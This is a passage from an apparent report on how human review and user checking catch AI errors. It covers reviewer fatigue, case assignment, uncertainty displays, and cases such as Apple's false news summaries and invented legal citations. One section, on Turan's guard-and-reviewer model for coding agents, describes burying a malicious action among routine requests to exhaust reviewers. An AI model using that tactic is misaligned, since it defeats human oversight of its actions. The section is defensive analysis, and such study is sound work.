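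Raising the threshold adds work and makes errors rarer in the queue. If the office sent reviewers another 600 applications on which the model was right 95% of the time, the share of wrong proposals would fall from 20% to 12.5%. Reviewers might then miss more of the original 120 errors.

### Fatigue

Each of the office's six reviewers decides about 100 applications a day, and the last may not get as much attention as the first. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17 to about 28 for every 100 women without cancer.

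Mou and colleagues also looked at people who had labelled simple photographs online. They found nine whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the dataset's attention checks. Passing an attention check therefore doesn't guarantee steady work, though nine cases can't establish how common such declines are.

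Most research on deferral assumes that a reviewer's accuracy never changes. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead use a curve in which accuracy rises as the person warms up and then falls towards a lower level. In the mildest of their three example curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and ends near 70%. Stretched over 100 applications, that curve gives an average error rate of about 19%, which is above the rate at which the office's reviews stop paying for themselves. The researchers chose the curves to test their software, so the 19% figure isn't a forecast for loan reviewers.

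Their software counts how many cases a reviewer has already taken and learns when to stop sending more. Mou and colleagues instead use the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers, which can track both declines in accuracy and recoveries, such as after lunch. But their system gets new results only from cases that it sends to the reviewer and that someone later checks. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it gets no evidence that the reviewer has recovered. Both methods beat alternatives that ignored changes in accuracy, but both were tested on simulated reviewers.

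### Why more review can be less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to AI coding agents, which can delete files or deploy software. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and a person must approve the others. Turan assumes that this person's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

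the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far beyond C)

C is the number of reviews a person can do before getting tired. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, where it stays.

Turan ran this model on 125 actions that he had labelled himself:

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
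|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates too little, dangerous actions go ahead without review, but if it escalates everything, a reviewer with a C of 25 is at the 20% floor for roughly the last 60 actions. Removing a harmless action from the queue moves every later one forward, so the reviewer reaches some dangerous actions while still alert. At the floor, even letting a dangerous action through unreviewed makes little difference, because the reviewer would have stopped it only one time in five.

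An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. When a guard escalated 26% of routine actions, its reviewer stayed fresh enough to catch the malicious one.

Turan acknowledges that he didn't study any people and that the peak below full escalation follows from the fatigue he assumed. If reviewers' accuracy declined slowly enough, reviewing everything would be safest. Reviewers in the model also take no breaks and never make a mistake when fresh. About two-thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary coding, so the 64% and 72% don't show how much a real team should escalate. The model does give the office a reason to check whether its reviewers make more errors as the day goes on.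 If their error rate reached 10% by late afternoon, the threshold formula would give 0.86 for those hours instead of 0.93.

### Matching cases to reviewers

Reviewers also differ from one another. Suppose the office has 50 applications from employees and 50 from self-employed people, and two reviewers who can take 50 each:

| | Errors on employees | Errors on self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 4% |
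| Ben | 3% | 15% |

Ana is better at both kinds of application, so a rule that sends each one to the best reviewer would give her all 100. If she fills her day with employees' applications because they arrive first, Ben gets the self-employed ones and the pair make 8.5 errors on average. If Ana takes the self-employed applicants, where her advantage is larger, they make 3.5, compared with six under random assignment.

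*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assigning cases across a whole team of reviewers. One model estimates the chance that an automatic decision would be right. Another estimates the chance that a particular reviewer would be right on a particular case. A solver then assigns a batch of cases, such as a day's work, to get the best expected result without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Training requires a past decision from just one reviewer per case, which is what most offices have. Only the solver uses the workload limits, so an office could change them every morning without retraining the models.

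They tested it on a public dataset of one million generated applications for bank accounts, modelled on anonymised real ones, of which 1.1% are fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications. The method then divided these between nine simulated fraud analysts and a classifier, each with about a tenth of the work. In the main setting, wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudster. The table gives the cost per 100 alerts when the alert model flagged fewer applications, with a missed fraud counting as 1:

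| Policy | Cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 |
| Let the classifier decide them all | 4.58 |
| Assign cases at random | 4.0 |
| An earlier method for deferring to several people | 3.63 |
| The method of Alves and colleagues | 3.40 |

Across six settings with different costs and alert rates, Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. In their published figures, the average gap with random assignment is about 13%, but in one setting the method did no better than random. In the two settings where rejecting an honest customer cost least, its estimates of who would be right ranked decisions worse than chance. The analysts in these 2024 results were simulated, and real ones may be harder to predict.

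The method can also make a good reviewer look bad. If Ana gets mostly difficult applications, her error rate rises while Ben's falls, and a manager who compares the two may reward the wrong person. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh training data.

### Testing the model and its reviewers together

An organisation can judge the whole arrangement by a single number, the share of all cases that end in a correct decision:

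reliability = coverage × success rate on released cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' success rate

For the office, overall accuracy is 0.94 × 0.99 + 0.06 × 0.97, or 98.88%, which leaves the 112 wrong decisions a day. In READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues tested on clinical audits, this formula determines whether a system is fit to deploy.

The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 audits, each of which had to end in one of four verdicts: yes, no, too little data, or medically ambiguous. A correct "too little data" counted as a success because it answers the audit question and is separate from the choice to defer the case to a person. The researchers used half the audits to find the threshold that sent the fewest cases to people while keeping estimated reliability five points above the target, then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half. A threshold passed only if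 the lower 95% confidence bound on the system's reliability reached the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds passed with the five-point margin and 46% passed without it.

No clinician reviewed the deferred audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, then calculated how low this figure could go before each system failed. With a reliability target of 76%, they found:

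| System | Share sent to reviewers | Lowest reviewer success rate that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | none |

GPT-5.6-Luna would miss the target if reviewers were right on 88% of its deferred cases instead of 90%. GLM-5.2 sent so few cases to reviewers that it would miss the target even if the reviewers made no mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the target only by sending every case to a person, because it gave only five confidence levels and no lower threshold met the target.

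If reviewers are right on 90% of cases, as assumed here, and the systems do no better on the cases they keep, no threshold can raise reliability above 90%. Even at a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of its cases to people.

Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that a different threshold sends reviewers a different mix of cases, so assuming a fixed success rate may be wrong. An organisation therefore needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases they get. The office could draw 100 decided applications at random from the queue, have two other reviewers decide each one independently, and settle disagreements by discussion. This would cost $800 in wages, plus the time spent on discussions. If the original reviewers were wrong on three of the 100, the 95% interval for their error rate would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%, well below the 16% at which review no longer pays for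 itself.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about cases that have no clear answer. Turan had three language-model personas label his 125 actions, to stand in for cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. When the office's reviewers differ this much, the office should first clarify the rule they are applying, because counting either side's decisions as errors would be arbitrary.

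### Signing without reading

Reviewers can also sign off on cases without reading them. In 2023, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* described a system called PXDX at the American health insurer Cigna. Software flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, then sent them to company doctors to refuse. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took about ten seconds.

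Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at the office's five minutes each. Nobody can open a medical record in a second, so the signatures added almost nothing to the software's decision. Appeals were unlikely to make up for this, since Cigna had estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PXDX checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and helps doctors get paid faster. It also says the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. That answers the charge that patients went untreated, but patients can still be billed when a claim is refused. Cigna also doesn't explain what a doctor could have contributed in 1.2 seconds.

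Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, addresses this kind of sign-off. Before an insurer refuses a claim or prior authorisation request on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the refusal individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on a recommendation from another source, which would include software. An insurer might still argue that a mismatch between codes is a billing matter outside the law. Like the EU's rules on human oversight, the law sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would need other evidence that the director had considered the case.

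The office can find such evidence in its own logs. Its model is wrong on 20% of deferred applications, so a careful reviewer should overrule about 20 proposals in 100. A reviewer who overrules only two in 100 is probably accepting whatever the model proposes, even if the software records five minutes on every file. If all six reviewers accepted every proposal, the 120 errors would remain and the office would still pay $2,400 a day in wages. A reviewer could reach the expected rate by overruling proposals at random, but the planted errors that Reid and colleagues recommend would expose this.

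## When every output looks equally certain, users do the checking

An organisation can avoid paying reviewers by having no review queue. It then shows every output the same way and leaves users to find the mistakes. Many chatbots, search summaries and writing assistants work like this.

### How the doubt gets lost

Most of these systems compute some measure of uncertainty. It is imperfect, but at the office it flags 120 of the model's 214 errors. A uniform interface leaves this information out and shows uncertain answers in the same typeface and assured tone as reliable ones, so users can only check every answer or trust them all.

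Checking is also harder than it sounds. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman and Kummerfeld (2024) point out that users have to notice and judge an AI's choice before they can correct it. Glassman once searched Google for how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age. An AI-generated answer gave rates of 5.1% to 6.9% for women over 35. A second box further down seemed to confirm these rates, but both answers came from the same web page. That page said the figures covered only women using assisted reproduction and gave an even higher rate for women under 35, but the answers left out both facts. The numbers were copied correctly, so the search results showed no sign of a problem.

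She had better luck when she searched for how much folate to take in pregnancy, because two answers differed tenfold. She opened both sources and found that one quoted advice from 1992 and the other applied only to high-risk pregnancies. If the answers had agreed, she might have had no reason to check them.

### The office without its queue

Suppose the office closes its queue and sends all 10,000 decisions straight to users without marking the 600 doubtful ones. If users check each decision for one minute, they spend about 167 hours a day, more than three times the 50 hours the office's reviewers spent on the 600 at five minutes each. Users spend about 163 of those 167 hours checking decisions that were already correct.

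The office's accounts show only the $2,400 saved in review wages. The 167 hours of checking are spread over thousands of people, each of whom loses a minute and has little reason to complain. If they check nothing, all 214 errors go uncorrected.

The comparison changes when the users' time has a price. At the reviewers' wage of $48 an hour, a one-minute check costs 80 cents and 10,000 checks cost $8,000:

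| Arrangement | Hours of checking | Errors left | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide the 600 doubtful cases | 50 | 112 | $13,600 |
| Users check nothing | 0 | 214 | $21,400 |
| Users check everything and catch half the errors | 167 | 107 | $18,700 |
| Users check everything and catch 70% | 167 | 64 | $14,400 |
| Users check everything and catch 90% | 167 | 21 | $10,100 |

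User checking beats the queue if users catch at least 74% of the errors. A one-minute look at a loan decision may not catch that many, since people often miss errors this rare. The table also omits the errors users would add by overturning correct decisions. If they overturned 1% of correct decisions, they would add about 98 errors, at a cost of $9,800.

A single user faces a smaller version of the same calculation. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss that would fall on the user, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

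e × d × L > c

With a uniform interface, e is 2.14% for every decision. If a wrong decision costs the user $100, checking pays when d is above 37%. Unless users can tell risky decisions from safe ones themselves, checking pays for all 10,000 or for none. If the user bears only $20 of the loss, a check is worth at most 43 cents to them, which is less than it costs, although the error still costs $100 in total.

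If the office marked the 600 doubtful decisions, the error rate would be 20% among those and 1% among the rest. Users could check the marked decisions in ten hours and find up to 120 errors, or one every five minutes. Among the other 9,400, finding an error would take at least 100 minutes on average. People may not respond to the marks as this arithmetic suggests, but experiments can test that.

### When users are the right people to check

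User checking can be the cheapest arrangement when the user has the evidence at hand, errors are easy to notice, the check is quick, and the user bears the loss. The first two conditions make d high, the third makes c low, and the fourth means L covers the whole harm.

The meeting note that Abbas and colleagues use as an example meets all four. The person who asks an assistant to rewrite it was at the meeting, can read the new version in half a minute, will probably notice a wrong name at once, and will be embarrassed if it goes out. A reviewer would take longer and know less, so sending the note to a queue would be a waste.

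The office could also ask applicants to check the income figure its software reads from their payslips. At ten seconds each, 10,000 applicants would spend about 28 hours on this in total. They know what they earn, and they have a reason to correct a figure that is too low, since it could get their loan refused. But a figure that is too high helps them, so some would leave it alone, and the office would still have to look for those errors itself.

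Designers can also make errors easier to notice. Glassman and Kummerfeld recommend, as an alternative to summaries, a display that keeps the whole document and varies how strongly each word stands out. They say it lets people read faster and understand just as much. A reader who doubts the AI's choice of emphasis can read the fainter words, which a summary would have removed.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

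In December 2024, iPhones began combining several notifications from one app into an AI-written summary. For news apps, the summaries looked as if they came from the publisher. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that some BBC readers saw a summary falsely saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Willison (2024) describes another summary that turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested".

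Apple defended the summaries in a statement quoted by Android Authority, saying that an icon identified them and that the original was "a quick tap away". Readers could therefore check a summary in seconds, but a false headline about a famous murder suspect looks much like a true one, so they had little reason to tap. Someone who opens every notification to check its summary also gets no benefit from the summaries, which Apple's *iPhone User Guide* still describes as a way to scan notifications for key details.

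The false alert mostly harmed people other than its readers. A misled reader might repeat the story, but it carried the BBC's name and was about Mangione, and neither could correct it before it appeared. Willison believed that a small model on each phone wrote the summaries, in which case no editor could have seen them first. He concluded that headline summaries need human review, which would be hard to combine with that design.

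The BBC complained in December. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) reports that on 6 January 2025, Apple promised to make clearer which notifications were summaries and asked users to report unexpected ones. Both measures left the checking to readers, and Six Colors (2025) said they were not enough.

Ten days later, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next update. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that summaries for other apps changed to italics. Readers can use the italics to recognize text written by software, but not to tell which summaries are wrong. Switching off the whole category did more, because it amounts to abstaining on every headline where an error could do this kind of harm.

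News summaries returned in iOS 26 with a new look, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. Gadget Hacks, citing The Verge, says that people who chose the news category during setup saw a red warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning, followed by "Verify information."

### An airline's chatbot and the page it linked to

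After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page where the policy was the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to pay.

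Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest covering interest and fees.

The evidence was one click away, a check would have taken about a minute, and Moffatt stood to lose hundreds of dollars. Even at a 2% chance of error, a check that was certain to catch it would have been worth about C$13. But the chatbot's answer was specific and came from the airline, so Moffatt had no reason to suspect it. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it after the trip.

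Air Canada argued that the right information was on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that the airline hadn't explained why its bereavement page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should check one part of the site against another. He also rejected what he took to be the airline's claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He found that the company had a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and that it had not done so.

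The ruling also makes economic sense because the airline wrote the policy and could correct the chatbot's answer once for everyone, while each customer would have to discover the contradiction separately. But most people won't spend 15 months on a claim of this size, and a traveller who gave up after the first refusal would have recovered nothing.

The ruling is a weak precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, the tribunal is not a court. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether a clear term would have protected the airline.

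The award shows how easily an error can go unnoticed even when all the evidence is on the page. Rivers made two C$10 mistakes when adding up the fares, both at Moffatt's expense. He awarded damages of C$650.88, but his own figures add up to C$670.88. The wrong totals look just like correct ones, though anyone can find the mistakes with a calculator.

### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and lawyers have kept filing similar briefs. Lawyers should be better placed than airline customers to check what a chatbot tells them, because they know how to find a case and professional rules make them answerable for everything they file.

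*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). Neither number is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations escaped notice.

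New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools explain most of the decline, and that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The remaining errors may also be harder for a court to spot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases cited in a brief with these errors exist, so looking them up doesn't reveal the problem.

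Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and so has an interest in the subject, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the list as of 12 October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. In the 158 lawyer entries with a real sum, the median was $3,000 and the largest $110,204, in an Oregon case. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Vaquill also counted 116 lawyer entries with a professional sanction.

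Some penalties go well beyond a fine. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said this was the highest such sum in the country. A New York court entered judgment against a client because the client's lawyer kept citing invented cases after several warnings, according to the National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*.

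How well a lawyer can check depends on the kind of error. Hicks matches four kinds with what catches them:

| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free online lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a case |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

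Suppose a brief cites 20 cases. Confirming that each case exists might take a minute, or 20 minutes in all. Reading the relevant part of each might take 15 minutes, or five hours in all. A proper check would therefore take up the afternoon that the lawyer used AI to save. Lawyers who buy a specialist tool still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools.

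A Louisiana lawyer's clerk found invented quotations in a first draft that the lawyer had written with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented and fined him $1,000, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Because the lawyer knew about the invented quotations in the first draft, ignorance of the risk can't explain why he didn't check the corrected one.

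Court filings meet the conditions only in part. The evidence is available, and lawyers can quickly check whether a cited case exists. But the errors are hard to notice, because legal citations follow a fixed format that language models easily imitate. The lawyer also bears only some of the loss. The client may lose the case, the opposing side pays its own lawyers to search for decisions that don't exist, and judges lose time. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which a dissenting judge complained that hallucinated citations had made the court's work harder, but the majority imposed no sanction.

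People without a lawyer bear more of the loss themselves, but the duty to check is much harder for them to meet. Many won't know that a lookup tool exists or how to tell whether a case supports their argument.

Courts are right to hold lawyers responsible for what they sign, but the companies that make the tools could do the easiest check for everyone. The non-profit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, offers software that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. A provider could run every citation through it before showing an answer, though the lawyer would still have to read the cases. National Magazine (2026) objects that every institutional response in Canada has targeted the users rather than the companies whose products invent the cases.

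### Counting the users' time

Court orders occasionally show what correcting AI output costs other people. An American law firm paid more than $55,000 towards its opponent's legal fees after one of its lawyers repeatedly filed invented quotations and citations, according to the National Law Review. In New York, a judge awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered another attorney's false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. At an assumed $500 an hour, these sums would pay for about 110 and 78 hours of work. They probably cover arguing about the errors as well as finding them, and both cases were unusually bad, so they aren't representative of ordinary office work.

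An organisation that asks users only how long they spend correcting AI output could easily underestimate the time they lose, because the answers would leave out checking. If the office's users find all 214 errors and take ten minutes to fix each, fixing takes about 36 hours, compared with 167 hours for checking, so the survey would miss more than four-fifths of the total.

Users who check nothing would report no correction time, even though every error would remain, so a low figure can mean either that the output is good or that users aren't checking it. The office would learn more by giving users a sample of decisions with known errors, timing their checks, and counting the errors they find. That would give it estimates of c and d. It would still have to find out who bears the consequences of the errors that users miss.

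### What a general disclaimer changes

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" can raise a user's estimate of e, but it raises it equally for every output. Someone who assumed the office's decisions were always right may start checking after learning that about 2% are wrong. But the notice doesn't show them which decisions to check first, make any check quicker, or help them recognise an error.

Users may also have forgotten the notice by the time they need it. Apple's iOS 18.3 warning appeared in the settings when a user turned summaries on, but a false summary might arrive weeks later. According to the BBC's analysis, placing AI text prominently, such as at the top of a search results page, implies that it is reliable, regardless of any disclaimer.

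A label that appears on everything doesn't help people decide what to check. Some courts require lawyers to label anything they produced with AI, partly so that judges know which briefs to double-check. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal journalist Joe Patrice predicts that AI will soon be part of so much software that every brief would need the label. Florida's courts instead require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. This rule makes the duty to check explicit, but the check takes as long as before.

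A disclaimer may have more effect on who pays. Business Law Today advises companies to warn consumers about the limits of their AI tools, and a clear warning might have made Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot look less reasonable. But a warning to iPhone users doesn't help the BBC, which never agreed to have its headlines rewritten.

A warning about a particular output is much more useful than a general one. If one of 20 citations is marked "We could not find this case," a lawyer knows which to look up first. Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's answers with its own policy pages and withheld any that disagreed. Moffatt would then have had nothing to check.

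## Showing users which outputs are uncertain

A warning about a particular output lets users spend their time where the errors are. The warning can be a phrase, a percentage, a mark on one passage, a reason for the doubt or a question to the user. The system can also withhold the answer and offer a person's help instead.

Experiments on uncertainty displays measure what people report thinking of the system (trust), how often they follow its answers (reliance), and how often their final decision is right (accuracy). These measures can change separately. People who follow fewer answers become more accurate only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones.

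### "I'm not sure, but…"

An expression of doubt is easy to add and needs no explanation. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested its effect in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, where 404 people each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, in the first person for one group and in an impersonal form for the other.

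| | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Right when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

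The first-person phrase reduced reliance and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The impersonal phrase had weaker effects on both, and these could be due to chance. There was little change in how trustworthy people thought the system was, but those who saw the first-person phrase were less keen to use it. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to leave the phrase out.

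The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so they couldn't have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They seem to have made people warier in general, which helps when half the answers are wrong. The office's model is right on about 98% of applications, so the same wariness could lead users to overturn more right decisions than wrong ones.

The exact wording also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". So a system that opens with "maybe" when it is right four times in five will lead people to disregard mostly correct answers.

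When an answer has no phrase marking its uncertainty, people guess the model's confidence from the rest of the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, people who read the ordinary explanations gave the right one the higher estimate in 59% to 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence scores were higher for the right answer in about 75% to 78% of pairs. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

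The same researchers had collected people's estimates for answers that began with different degrees of doubt. They simulated a system that expresses doubt when it should by keeping only the estimates for answers whose wording matched the model's confidence. These estimates were closer to the truth, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, when people changed a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer didn't help people replace it with a better one, because they knew too little about the subjects.

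### Percentages

A percentage lets users apply their own threshold. Someone who would lose $100 from a wrong answer and can check it reliably for $5 should check anything below 95%. This works only if the user reads the number as the chance that the answer is right.

Many people misread confidence percentages. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* Some took a percentage to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

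Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, using questions on gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some answers came with an indicator (a percentage, a label, confident or doubtful wording, or sources), and others had none. The indicators had small effects on what people thought of the chatbot, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether any indicator leads to better decisions.

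A badly calibrated confidence score can do harm even when users read it correctly. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that overstated confidence led people to follow wrong advice and understated confidence led them to reject right advice. In both cases, the advice improved their accuracy less than it would have with well-calibrated confidence. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, finds that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Raw scores are therefore likely to mislead users most on hard cases, where users most need a warning. Organisations should correct the scores against labelled cases before displaying them.

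### Marks inside the answer

Marking the doubtful passages in a long answer lets users check those passages instead of the whole page. A single confidence percentage doesn't show which claims are doubtful.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared a single score with two more detailed displays. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants were split equally into four groups. The first saw no sign of uncertainty, and the second saw one score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

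Shading uncertain words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. The shading may have reassured people about the unshaded text. It can also mark a correct fact as uncertain because the model could word it in several ways.

The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement almost unchanged, but the share of questions on which people opened a source fell from 55.7% to 31.8%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer instead of looking for outside evidence. No display reliably changed the accuracy of final decisions, which was 65.7% with no display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Each display had its own layout and its own way of estimating uncertainty, so the differences may not come from the level of detail alone.

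Marks can also show users the evidence for an output. The system in *HoT* (2025) highlights the facts in a question that support its answer. In a test, 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading problems, and the highlights made checking faster. The paper also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate. For the office, linking a doubtful income figure to its source payslip would probably save users more time than shading the figure red.

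### Reasons and questions

Explaining why the AI is uncertain, for example "these two payslips don't match", gives users something specific to check, but the experimental evidence so far is discouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale. Their self-reported reliance on the AI didn't differ reliably either.

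Explaining an AI's answer can make people more confident in it without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time by themselves, 49.8% after seeing an AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the same stages. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many people were rejecting good advice.

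A clarifying question can get a missing fact from the user, but answering questions can make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant to make everyday choices, such as which smart lock to buy. For each choice, half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw one plan that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one, such as by allowing two weeks for a lock that had to be installed within one week.

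| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The assistant's questions increased reliance on good and bad plans by similar amounts, although people's general trust in the assistant didn't change. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a flawed plan when the flaw was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed that the assistant had dealt with whatever it asked about. The questions were about tastes, not facts the model was unsure of, so questions about uncertain facts might have a different effect. An office that asks an applicant for a missing payslip should still show the applicant the income figure read from the payslip and ask them to confirm it.

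### Withholding the answer

People find it hard to ignore an answer on the screen, even when it comes with a warning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people almost stopped saying "I don't know" when they could get an AI's answer. This happened even in an experiment where all the AI's answers were wrong, and also when people earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by abstaining.

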